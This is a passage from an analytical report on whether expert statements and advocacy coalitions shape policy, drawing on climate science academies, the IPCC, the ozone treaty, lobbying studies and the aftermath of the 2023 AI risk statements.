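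On 1 July the Russian academy's council on climate change asked the academy's president, Yuri Osipov, to withdraw his signature. The council's head, Yuri Izrael, called the signature a "misunderstanding" and said that the council had discussed the text together only that day, according to a RIA Novosti report copied in *Russian academicians have not changed their position on the Kyoto Protocol* (borislvin, 2005). The report describes only a request, which Osipov still had to consider, although the Reason Foundation's commentary reprinted a claim that the academy had publicly retracted its support.

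An academy's signature may therefore represent its president's judgement more than its members'. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS joins science academies across the world in urging world leaders* (2005) likewise says that the academy's president signed with his counterparts. *Royal Society to Update Its Guide to Climate Change Science* (2010) reports that 43 fellows of Britain's academy later protested that some of its statements on climate change, including comments by May, were oversimplified, and that the society agreed to revise its guide.

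The political scientist Roger Pielke objected to advocacy by academies. In a July 2005 essay, reprinted in *Pielke's Perspective* (Pielke 2015), he argues that governments trust academies because they do not fit science to a political agenda, and that advocacy uses up this trust. He adds that publicly funded academies are not clearly accountable to anyone when they campaign. He also thinks that academies that take a side in an existing debate lose the chance to suggest new options, which can break a deadlock. He would prefer them to set out a wider range of policies and leave the choice to others.

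Pielke's warning fits May's press release better than the joint statement. The eleven academies asked governments to study possible targets but did not choose one, which is close to the role he recommends. The US academy also kept its audience in Congress. Alberts's successor, Ralph Cicerone, testified at the Senate hearing in July. His written testimony, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-1003*, repeats the joint statement's main conclusion but replaces "prompt action" with "cost-effective steps".

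### Later statements, including those on AI

The academies became more specific. The Royal Society's *Climate change adaptation and the transition to a low carbon society* (2008) records a request that G8 leaders commit to halving global emissions by 2050. The leaders endorsed that goal as a shared vision at their summit the following month. They had already promised at the previous year's summit to consider the same target seriously, so the academies' success is less striking than it first appears. *Science academies urge G8 commitment to carbon storage* (2008) reports that the academies had complained about slow progress on emissions. The shared vision did not bind any country to act.

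The academies of the G7 countries, the same group without Russia, issued a joint statement on AI and society in 2024. At their summit in Apulia, Italy, that June, the G7 leaders promised a label for companies that follow a voluntary code of conduct on advanced AI, and an action plan on AI at work. The code came from a process that the G7 had begun under Japan's presidency in 2023, so the leaders would probably have continued it without the academies. The sequence of events is therefore weak evidence that the academies influenced the leaders. The academies' AI statements also have no counterpart to the leaked draft of 2005, in which negotiators quoted the experts directly.

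### How the climate panel works

The IPCC involves governments from the start. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set it up in 1988, and 195 countries now belong to it. It does no research of its own. Every six or seven years, its three working groups assess published studies of the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to limit it. Each report goes through five stages:

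1. Governments approve an outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and scientists whom the governments have elected choose among them, with attention to expertise and to a mix of countries.
3. The authors write a first draft, on which any expert may comment.
4. Experts and governments comment on a second draft and on a draft summary for policymakers. Review editors check that the authors deal with every comment.
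5. Government delegates meet for about a week and approve the summary line by line. They also accept the long chapters behind it, but do not edit these in the same way.

The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors, who answered more than 78,000 comments.

IPCC reports use standard terms for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "extremely likely" at least 95%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Because the terms are defined, an author who thinks the probability is 70% cannot accept "very likely" and privately read it as 70%, the kind of ambiguity that drafters of open letters sometimes exploit.

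Delegates must approve the summary of an IPCC report by consensus, so any country can hold up a sentence, but the authors are in the room and can refuse wording that the chapters do not support. Governments influence the summary mostly by removing material. In Berlin in 2014, they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by national income, because some of them feared that negotiators would use the groups to assign responsibility. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read. In return, the authors get a summary that every government has accepted and cannot easily dismiss later as the opinion of outsiders.

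### Climate reports and climate treaties

If expert agreement drove policy by itself, stronger findings should have led to stronger treaties. The record does not follow this pattern.

| IPCC report | Finding on human influence | Agreement that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The observed warming could still be largely natural | 1992 climate convention, with no binding cuts |
| 1995 | The evidence suggests "a discernible human influence" | 1997 Kyoto Protocol, with binding cuts for developed countries averaging 5.2% |
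| 2001 | Humans likely caused most recent warming | 2001 Marrakesh rules for carrying out the Kyoto Protocol |
| 2007 | Very likely | 2009 Copenhagen Accord, with voluntary pledges |
| 2013 | Extremely likely | 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target |
| 2021 | Unequivocal | 2023 Dubai decision, a non-binding call to move away from fossil fuels |

Governments acted fastest on the IPCC's first report, whose finding was the weakest. The report clearly helped to put climate change on the agenda, and it predicted serious warming even though it could not yet detect the human share. Boisson de Chazournes notes in *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* that more than 140 states negotiated the 1992 convention in under seventeen months, and she describes it as the international response to scientists' warnings. But it was easier for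 states to agree quickly because the convention did not require any of them to make a specific cut.

The Kyoto cuts were binding, but they covered only developed countries, and the United States never ratified them. The Senate had voted unanimously in 1997 against a treaty of that kind. The vote had little to do with doubts about the IPCC; the senators' main objections were that developing countries would be exempt and that the US economy would suffer. The Paris Agreement swapped binding cuts for much wider participation. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 60% between 1990 and 2023. They might have risen further without the IPCC, but there is no way to test this.

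The IPCC's influence is easier to trace in one British law. At Paris, governments invited the IPCC to report on what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C. In October 2018 it reported that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050, meaning that people would remove as much from the air as they emit. The same month, the British government asked its official climate advisers what the report meant for its targets. The following May they recommended net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and in June 2019 Parliament wrote that target into law, replacing a target of an 80% cut. School strikes and protests added pressure that spring, but the government had requested the advice before most of them and had cited the IPCC's report as its reason.

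### Why the ozone treaty led to binding cuts

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that worked. Chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992, when they agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 1996. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the controlled substances, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

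The science was not settled when they signed. British researchers had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but it was 1988 before a panel of scientists showed that CFCs were the cause. The chemical company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, then promised to stop making them. The stronger evidence helps to explain the later, deeper cuts, but it came too late to explain the first ones.

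CFCs were also a much easier problem than fossil fuels, which supply most of the world's energy. A few companies made most CFCs. Substitutes were not ready in 1987, but DuPont had said in 1986 that it could develop some within about five years if regulation created a market. Pielke cites these substitutes as an example of a new option that broke a stalemate. The harm was easy to picture, because more ultraviolet light means more skin cancer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that the United States expected to gain from the Montreal Protocol even if it acted alone, but to lose from the Kyoto Protocol.

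The treaty's design helped too. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a company could not escape the rules by moving its factory to one of them. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for it. The protocol also requires expert panels to report at least every four years. One of these panels covers technology and draws some of its members from industry, so it could tell governments which uses of CFCs already had a replacement, and the next round of cuts could follow its advice. The climate panel also assesses technologies, but its member governments have no equivalent schedule of controls to tighten.

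One part of the ozone story does support speaking with one voice. In the early 1980s several national bodies published separate assessments with different emphases, and Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, argues that each side could cite whichever suited it. In 1985 a single international assessment led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization ended this. It came out around the same time as news of the ozone hole and shortly before DuPont changed its position, so its separate effect is impossible to measure. But Parson's explanation is plausible, and it describes a weakness of separate voices when officials want an excuse to wait.

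### Whether consensus makes scientists too cautious

A group that must agree may leave out whatever it cannot agree on. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised the IPCC for this in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), using its projections of sea-level rise as an example. The academies' 2005 statement had repeated the IPCC's earlier range of 0.1 to 0.9 metres by 2100. In 2007 the IPCC gave a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. The new upper figure looked reassuring, but it excluded the possibility that the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would slide into the sea faster, which models could not yet represent. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted the IPCC to report such disagreements and, where models fail, to use other evidence such as structured surveys of experts.

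In an invented example, seven of ten authors think there is a 5% chance of a dangerous rise in sea level, and the other three think it is 40%. The average is 15.5%. If they may publish only what all ten accept, they can write that the chance is at least 5%. An official who would build higher sea walls at 10% reads this and does nothing, although the average would have justified the walls.

Susan Solomon and others who wrote the 2007 report replied the next year that they had hidden nothing. The summary stated that its range left out rapid changes in ice flow, and that scientists understood these too poorly to give an upper limit. This is a good defence of their honesty, but a planner who copied the numbers from the table would have missed the warning. The IPCC later moved towards its critics' position. Its 2021 summary gave a likely range and separately stated that a sea-level rise approaching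 two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, proposed a broader explanation in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013). They argue that scientists value restraint and scepticism, and fear being embarrassed by a false alarm more than by a warning that turns out too mild. Their examples include sea level, Arctic sea ice, and the ozone hole, which no model had predicted. If they are right, separate voices would not entirely solve the problem, because a scientist writing alone has the same habits. A committee may strengthen those habits, since its most cautious member can object to any dramatic sentence.

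The IPCC has also erred in the other direction. Its 1990 report projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, but the rate since then has been closer to 0.2°C, partly because some greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the scenario assumed. A chapter of the 2007 report wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Reviewers had questioned the date, but the authors did not correct it. After the error became public, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body founded by the world's science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. The council's 2010 report recommended that review editors make sure authors respond properly to reviewers and that authors reflect genuine disagreements in the text.

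## What lobbying research says about coalitions

Science academies and the IPCC usually advise governments that want their advice. Most organisations that want to change a law must compete for attention, so many form coalitions. Political scientists have compared thousands of bills, regulations and campaigns to find out when coalitions work. They found that coalitions with varied members often do better than uniform ones, but size alone helps little.

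### What groups gain by working together

The simplest gain from a coalition is shared staff and skills. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) found that fewer than 60% of the US interest groups it studied had their own lobbyist, and under half had hired an outside one. Of the "sides", each made up of all the groups that wanted the same outcome, over 80% had a lobbyist of their own and three quarters had an outside one.

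Allies can greatly narrow the gap in resources between a weak group and a strong one. In a dispute over generic AIDS drugs for Africa, the protest group ACT UP, which had no lobbyists and no paid staff, faced the drug industry's trade association. Many other citizen groups agreed with ACT UP, while the drug companies had few allies. The companies' side still had more resources in total, but the gap was far smaller than the one between the trade association and ACT UP alone.

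*Co-operation as currency*, a study of lobbying in five European countries, treats cooperation as a resource that groups can use instead of money. Partners gather information, plan and announce a position together. Officials can also learn something new from that position. If a business association and a campaign group that normally oppose each other want the same rule, an official can expect less trouble after adopting it.

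Coordination also prevents allies from making contradictory requests, which make it easy for officials to adopt none of them. On 22 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, groups that wanted change opposed each other because they wanted different changes. Opponents of change nearly always formed a single side because they were all defending the existing policy.

### What cooperation costs

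Coalition partners have to spend time agreeing on what to say and, as with joint statements, may agree only on a weaker demand. A group may also lose some of its own contacts. If an official trusts one organisation's engineers and the coalition sends a spokesperson instead, the official hears less from those engineers. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, adds that working with unlikely partners could damage a group's reputation.

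Free riding is a problem for groups with a shared goal whether or not they form a coalition. Suppose ten organisations want a regulation that each values at $1 million. A technical report would cost $50,000 and raise the chance of getting the regulation by two percentage points. The report is worth $20,000 to each organisation, so none will pay for it alone, although it is worth $200,000 to the ten combined. If they split the cost, each pays $5,000 and gains a net $15,000.

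In Friedman and Heinle's (2019) mathematical model of lobbying, when the same policy applies to everyone, each group benefits from the others' lobbying and so has a reason to do less of its own. This gives the groups a reason to form a coalition. But coalition members may still be tempted to let others do the work, because they can lend their names and contribute nothing else. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that members may contribute more when the coalition includes allies of both political parties, if they take this as a sign that the coalition will win.

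### Numbers alone rarely win

Famous lobbying victories are a poor guide to lobbying in general, so Baumgartner and colleagues sampled organisations at random from US lobbying records, giving more weight to the most active. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified 214 sides across these issues, and followed each issue for four years.

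Nothing had changed by the end on about six in ten issues. The number of advocates on a side was only weakly related to whether that side succeeded, and the relationship could be due to chance. Sides that included organisations from *Fortune* magazine's list of the most powerful lobbies did no better, partly because those organisations opposed each other on 17 of the issues.

Resources such as money, staff and members had a modest effect when the researchers compared each side with its opponents. The table gives a side's estimated chance of getting its way within two years.

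| Side's goal | Weak position | Strong position |
|---|---|---|
| Keep existing policy | 76% | 94% |
| Change policy | 17% | 32% |

Here, a "weak" side is at the 20th percentile for its advantage over its opponents, and a "strong" side is at the 80th. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a side with a large advantage, because a powerful side tends to provoke powerful opposition.

The president's administration mattered more. A policy had an estimated 88% chance of surviving for two years when the administration was not trying to change it, and a 29% chance when it was. A group that persuades one government department may therefore gain more than a group that recruits fifty allies. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) similarly found that US officials respond to the whole line-up on an issue rather than to individual groups' resources.

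Baumgartner and colleagues put organisations on the same side if they wanted the same outcome, even if they had never spoken to each other. Their results are good evidence against predicting which side will win by counting the groups on it, but they cannot show whether ten groups that coordinate do better than ten that work separately.

### Why varied support helps

A committee chair in the US Congress has time for only a small share of the bills that members introduce, and prefers not to spend it on bills that will fail later. The political scientist Geoff Lorenz thinks chairs treat support from a variety of interest groups as a sign that a bill can survive. He tested this using the public positions that interest groups took on more than 4,700 bills between 2005 and 2014, and describes the results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*.

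Committees were more likely to take up bills whose supporters came from many industries and causes. Other things being equal, large coalitions did worse than small ones, and supporters' campaign contributions made almost no difference. Variety helped most when different parties controlled different parts of the government, because a bill then needed wider support. Lorenz gives the example of the 2017 Republican tax bill, which passed with fewer organisations supporting it than opposing it, but with supporters who represented a wider range of interests.

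Junk examined 122 coalitions working on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and found that variety can also be a disadvantage. Varied coalitions were more successful than uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less successful on issues that attracted few. Her explanation is that officials worry more about a political backlash when many groups are watching, and that outside pressure makes unlike partners put their differences aside. When few groups are involved, the partners still have to overcome their differences but get less in return.

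US agencies may respond differently from legislators. They write detailed regulations through a process called rulemaking, in which anyone can comment on a draft. In 2012 David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee found that coalitions influenced these rules when their members agreed on a position and some could supply technical information. *List of Key Terms* credits them with the distinction between technical and political information. If a rule would require a filter, for example, an engineer's estimate of its cost is technical information, and support for the rule from both filter manufacturers and doctors is political information.

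In *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, Maraam Dwidar (2021) used co-signed comments to study coalitions in rulemaking. She collected comments from 2004 to 2014 by groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. These groups were more likely to speak up for people with several disadvantages at once when they worked in coalitions, but working in a coalition was not by itself associated with more influence on those people's behalf. Coalitions had more influence when they included different types of organisation and had more money.

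Her second study covered coalition comments on nearly 350 rules. According to the Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that included different types of organisation, but did not favour those from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. Coalitions had more influence when they were larger and when the issue attracted little attention.

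Dwidar's result on size conflicts with Lorenz's, and her result on attention fits poorly with Junk's. The difference may come from what the coalitions were doing. Co-signing a comment takes much less cooperation than running a campaign together, so a varied membership may be less of a drawback, even on an issue that gets little attention. Agency staff also have to answer comments but do not need votes to pass a rule, whereas a committee chair needs votes to pass a bill. These explanations are plausible, but none of the three studies directly compared agencies with legislatures.

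Varied support may help even if the supporters write separately. In *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024) examined 1,914 climate-related bills in the California Assembly and the letters that 5,713 organisations had written to committees about them. They classified the organisations by type and subject and calculated an effective number of types, which is one divided by the sum of each type's squared share of the letters. If six of ten letters come from conventional energy organisations and four other types send one each, the effective number is 1/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 2.5. If all five types send two letters each, it is 5. This resembles the effective number of opinions, but it measures how varied the supporters are rather than how much they know.

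Bills with more varied letters of support were more likely to pass committee, even after the researchers accounted for lobbying. The link was strongest when established organisations lobbied little or not at all. The researchers' index of variety also rises with the number of letters from groups that are not major lobbyists, so it cannot fully separate variety from the number of letters. The researchers could not see which letter writers had coordinated, although they presume that many had. Legislators reading a list of supporters often cannot see this either, and may respond the same way to a coalition as to separate groups that happen to agree.

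### Many copies of one message

Mass comment campaigns are the closest thing to a test of whether repetition influences officials. In these campaigns, an organisation writes a comment on a draft regulation, and thousands of supporters submit identical or nearly identical copies. Brookings' *More than spam* calls them routine in US environmental rulemaking.

For *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), Steven Balla and colleagues collected about 1,000 mass comment campaigns on draft rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published between 2012 and 2016. They checked whether the agency responded to each comment and whether the final rule contained the requested changes. In a summary titled *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, Prasad, one of the researchers, compares the campaigns with comments that companies and other organisations submitted in their own words.

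| | Organisations' own comments | Mass campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 417 | 720 |
| Acknowledged by the EPA | 79% | 81% |
| Average references in the EPA's response | 14 | 3 |
| Match between requested and actual changes | 42% | 26% |

The EPA discussed the campaigns less and made fewer of the changes they wanted, though it did not ignore them. The average campaign had 10,487 submissions and a text of only 223 words. By contrast, a consumer group's comment on one climate rule had 16 pages of data, analysis and specific recommendations. An agency may have to defend its rule in court, where a good technical reason is more useful than the number of letters it received.

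The comparison is somewhat unfair to the campaigns. Environmental groups sponsored about 60% of the campaigns the researchers could classify, and campaigns mostly asked for stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter requirements or later deadlines. The EPA may have found the companies' requests easier to grant. *Public Pressure*, a study by Devin Judge-Lord, also finds that most commenters supported draft policies during the Obama administration, which was in office throughout the period Balla's team studied. A campaign that supports a draft succeeds if the agency leaves it unchanged, and a search for requested changes could miss that success.

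An open letter from experts has more authority than a form letter, and officials may care a lot about who signed it. But the comparison with form letters suggests that organisers should not expect another thousand signatures to influence officials as much as a good technical appendix would.

### Coalitions and causes that were already winning

Almost all of this research has to deal with selection, because groups choose when to form coalitions and their choice depends on how they expect an issue to turn out. Coalitions look more effective than they are when groups join campaigns that already seem likely to win, and less effective than they are when groups join because they fear losing something important.

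In an invented example, advocates have a 60% chance of success on each of 100 favourable issues and a 20% chance on each of 100 unfavourable ones, whether or not they form a coalition. If they form coalitions on 80 of the favourable issues and 20 of the unfavourable ones, coalitions will succeed 52% of the time on average and groups working alone 28%. A researcher who compares only these two rates will wrongly credit coalitions with a 24-point advantage.

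Now suppose a coalition raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, but groups form coalitions mostly when they are in trouble, on 20 favourable issues and 80 unfavourable ones. Coalitions then succeed 38% of the time and groups working alone 52%, which makes coalitions look harmful even though they improve the odds.

Baumgartner and colleagues sampled cases at random, which kept them from selecting dramatic ones, but lobbyists could still choose to work on those that looked promising. Most of the other studies use statistical controls to compare bills or coalitions that are similar in ways the researchers can measure. Lorenz and the California team could control for many features of a bill, but not for whether a committee chair had privately told groups it was going to pass. Groups that heard this might rush to support the bill, and its varied support would then be a result of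 its good prospects.

Some researchers try to model the selection itself. Haeder and Yackee did this in a study of more than 1,500 federal regulations that the White House budget office reviewed, and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the rules. A selection model estimates both which cases enter the comparison and what happens to them, and adjusts for hidden causes that affect both. It works best if the researcher knows of a factor that affects which cases enter but not the outcome. Such a factor is hard to find in lobbying, because almost anything that draws groups to an issue could also affect the decision.

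Judge-Lord notes in *Policy Influence* that organisations' decisions to launch public campaigns are related to their expected success. One way to address this is to compare the same organisation's results with and without a campaign. This accounts for permanent differences between organisations, such as the skill of their legal teams, but an organisation may still reserve its campaigns for particular kinds of policy dispute.

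An experiment avoids the problem because the researcher decides who sees a coalition. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) describes one in which Washington congressional staff took part in a simulated health policy debate. The researcher varied whether the interest group coalition was credible, to test whether staff rely on a coalition's reputation instead of examining its claims. Random assignment can show what causes staff members' choices in the exercise, but they don't have to face angry constituents or win a vote. Studies of real decisions include those pressures but can't show cause as clearly, and so far no design has both advantages.

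### Moderates and radicals

Allies can help each other without cooperating. Some campaigners believe that radicals make moderates look reasonable by making extreme demands or using disruptive tactics. Others fear that radicals discredit moderates too. Observational studies have trouble settling this because a group may turn radical after moderates have started to succeed.

For *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group whose demands and tactics the researchers randomly varied. The group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its tactics were either peaceful marches or blocking traffic, dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocating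 violence. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The table shows average support for the moderate group, with higher numbers meaning more support.

| First group's demands | Peaceful tactics | Radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| Radical | 5.12 | 5.17 |

Overall, radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25. In the second experiment, on climate groups and with a different scale, support rose from 69.31 to 73.15. Both effects are small, about 0.14 standard deviations.

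In the first experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. Radical demands lowered support for the group even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, and had no clear overall effect on support for the moderates.

This last result matters most for experts, who usually differ in their demands but use the same tactics. Scientists who want to ban superintelligence and scientists who want more testing both publish statements. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that calls for a ban make testing look moderate.

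Participants also read about the two groups one after the other, and Simpson and colleagues point out that this may encourage them to contrast the groups. In real life, people may hear about the groups weeks apart and remember only that both belong to the same movement.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *The radical flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2023) found that radicals increased support for moderates in a British dispute over university catering. In its second experiment, on an American campaign against fracking, the only effect was to reduce support for the radicals themselves. The samples were fairly small, at 485 and 455 people. In *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, moderate climate activists gained support by actively distancing themselves from radicals. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen concluded that radical groups can either strengthen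 or weaken moderate ones, as Climate Matters' *Study of the month* reports. All these experiments measure public support, and none shows that a government changed a policy.

### Do the same rules apply to experts?

Interest groups and experts offer officials different things. A farmers' union can tell a legislator how thousands of voters will react to a bill, but a thousand computer scientists are a tiny share of any electorate. Varied coalitions seem to have an advantage in Congress largely because they provide this kind of political information. A letter from scientists in ten disciplines may be better evidence than a letter from scientists in one discipline, but it does not show a committee chair that the bill has the votes. Support from a trade union, an insurers' association and a parents' group might help an AI safety bill more than additional signatures from professors.

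The research on agencies probably applies more directly to experts. Officials who write technical rules need information they can use and defend, which experts are well placed to supply. This favours detailed submissions, whether from one expert or several. It also makes coordination less necessary, since an agency can adopt a good calculation from one engineer without asking how many others agree.

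Unlike a business association or campaign group, a university scientist has no members to keep happy and may lose little by joining a coalition. But an official who sees the scientist as part of a lobby may trust their evidence less. Studies of business associations and campaign groups cannot measure this loss of trust, because officials already expect those groups to take sides.

One case from Baumgartner and colleagues' sample shows how experts and coalitions can reinforce each other. A report found that removing sulphur from petrol would cut harmful car emissions much more than alternatives such as redesigning engines. Environmentalists and car manufacturers both supported the change, and the scientific consensus was so strong that the main opponents, the oil refiners, had trouble arguing against it. The EPA adopted the rule, and the Bush administration later extended it to diesel. But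 the report suited the carmakers because it put the burden on fuel instead of engines, and they might have been harder to persuade if the evidence had favoured redesigning engines.

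## What followed the AI risk statements

Interest groups usually lobby on a particular bill, so researchers can check whether it passed. Few AI risk statements have named a bill, and the best-known ones were mostly calls for governments to take a danger seriously. Their effects are therefore easiest to look for in what officials discussed.

### Attention in 2023

News organisations in many countries covered the pause letter, and the subject reached the White House almost immediately. On 30 March 2023, a Fox News reporter asked President Biden's press secretary about the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die". She replied that the administration already had a process for handling AI risks. Yudkowsky had refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger, as he explained in *Time* magazine the day before. The letter probably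 helped him find a large audience.

Some politicians answered the statements directly. On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act wrote that they disagreed with the pause letter's more alarming claims but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. They asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen to convene a global summit. In June, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged governments to take seriously the scientists who had compared AI to nuclear war, a clear reference to the extinction statement. Neither response committed a government to anything.

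The US Senate's hearings are weaker evidence. On 16 May, a Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, an IBM executive, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter. On 25 July, it heard from Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had all signed the extinction statement. They could explain at length what its 22 words left out, and Amodei warned that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks. But the subcommittee had started its hearings before the extinction statement appeared, and all three were obvious witnesses anyway.

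The best evidence that a government's priorities changed that spring comes from Britain. On 29 March, four months after ChatGPT's release and as the pause letter was spreading, the government published a plan to leave AI to existing regulators, with no new law at first. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official summary mentioned "existential threats". All three executives signed the extinction statement, which appeared six days later. Sunak responded that the government was looking at the issue "very carefully", and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

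The order of events suggests that the company leaders had made their case in private before making it jointly in public. The statement may still have helped Sunak justify the summit to voters and other governments. In a speech in October, a week before the summit, he quoted the statement in full and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

One person writing alone also gained influence in Britain. In April 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race to what he called "God-like AI". Two months later the government chose him to lead its new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. He was also qualified because he had studied machine learning and invested in many AI companies.

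The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on research and to meet again, but accepted no binding limits on AI companies.

When von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September, she also proposed an international panel on AI similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The quotation proves that she knew of the statement, but people had suggested such a panel before 2023, so she may have used the warning to promote an existing idea.

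### ChatGPT as a rival explanation

Much of the political activity that campaigners can point to in the months after the two statements would probably have happened anyway. Politicians could see for themselves that the technology had changed. In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a resolution on AI that ChatGPT had written. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the May hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had composed.

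When Biden signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had been impressed by fake images of himself and his dog and by cloned voices. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, which Reed said had given the president more to worry about. Reed may have picked the most entertaining examples for a reporter, but his account fits the view that demonstrations influenced Biden at least as much as signed statements did.

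ChatGPT explains the timing of this activity better than its content. Using the chatbot could easily have made people worry about cheating, jobs or misinformation, but it would have given them little reason to compare AI to nuclear war. That comparison came from experts. Sunak, Guterres and von der Leyen all repeated it within five months of the extinction statement, which is good evidence that the statement changed what leaders said about AI. But individual experts were also spreading similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, gave many interviews after he left Google in May.

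Attention to AI risk also faded. For the Paris summit of February 2025, the organisers replaced "safety" with "action" in the title, and Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, told the delegates that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

### No government ordered a pause

The six months that the pause letter had asked for passed without a moratorium. Google was training its Gemini models during that time, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company in July.

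No government came closer to a pause than Italy's. On 31 March 2023, two days after the letter made headlines, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. The authority acted on privacy grounds, including a leak of users' data on 20 March, rather than in response to the letter.

Some of the letter's lesser requests did better. Biden's executive order required companies to report their safety tests for the largest training runs and told the Commerce Department to work on ways of labelling AI-generated content. The signatories had asked for oversight of powerful systems and for watermarking, but so had many other people, and seven companies had already promised the White House in July to develop watermarks. The wording of these measures is not distinctive enough to identify the letter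 as their source. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

No government adopted the prohibition the Future of Life Institute proposed in October 2025, and US policy at first moved in the other direction. That December, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service Yicai.

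Lack of public support does not explain this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polls in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Critics mostly objected that any country that stopped would fall behind. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plans for superintelligence.

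Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that stopping could still be in a country's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A racing state has a better chance of finishing first but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, which would harm both. The best choice depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains, and how sure the states are that superintelligence is possible.

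In a simplified, invented example, two equally capable states value finishing first safely at 1 and finishing second at 0, and each would lose C in a catastrophe. If both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If only one races, it has a 90% chance. A state that pauses and still finishes first does so safely.

- If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.765 − 0.135C. Pausing is better if C is above about 2.
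- If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.1 − 0.135C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing is better only if C is above about 22.

Both states race if C is below 2 and pause if it is above 22. Between those values, each will pause only if it expects the other to, so they need a way to check on each other. An expert warning could therefore change policy by persuading governments that C is higher than they thought, but if C stays in the middle range, a more alarming warning has no effect without verification.

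Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing the 2023 statements and opinion polls. The statements show what their signatories believed, but they don't show that governments' estimates changed. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement they defend.

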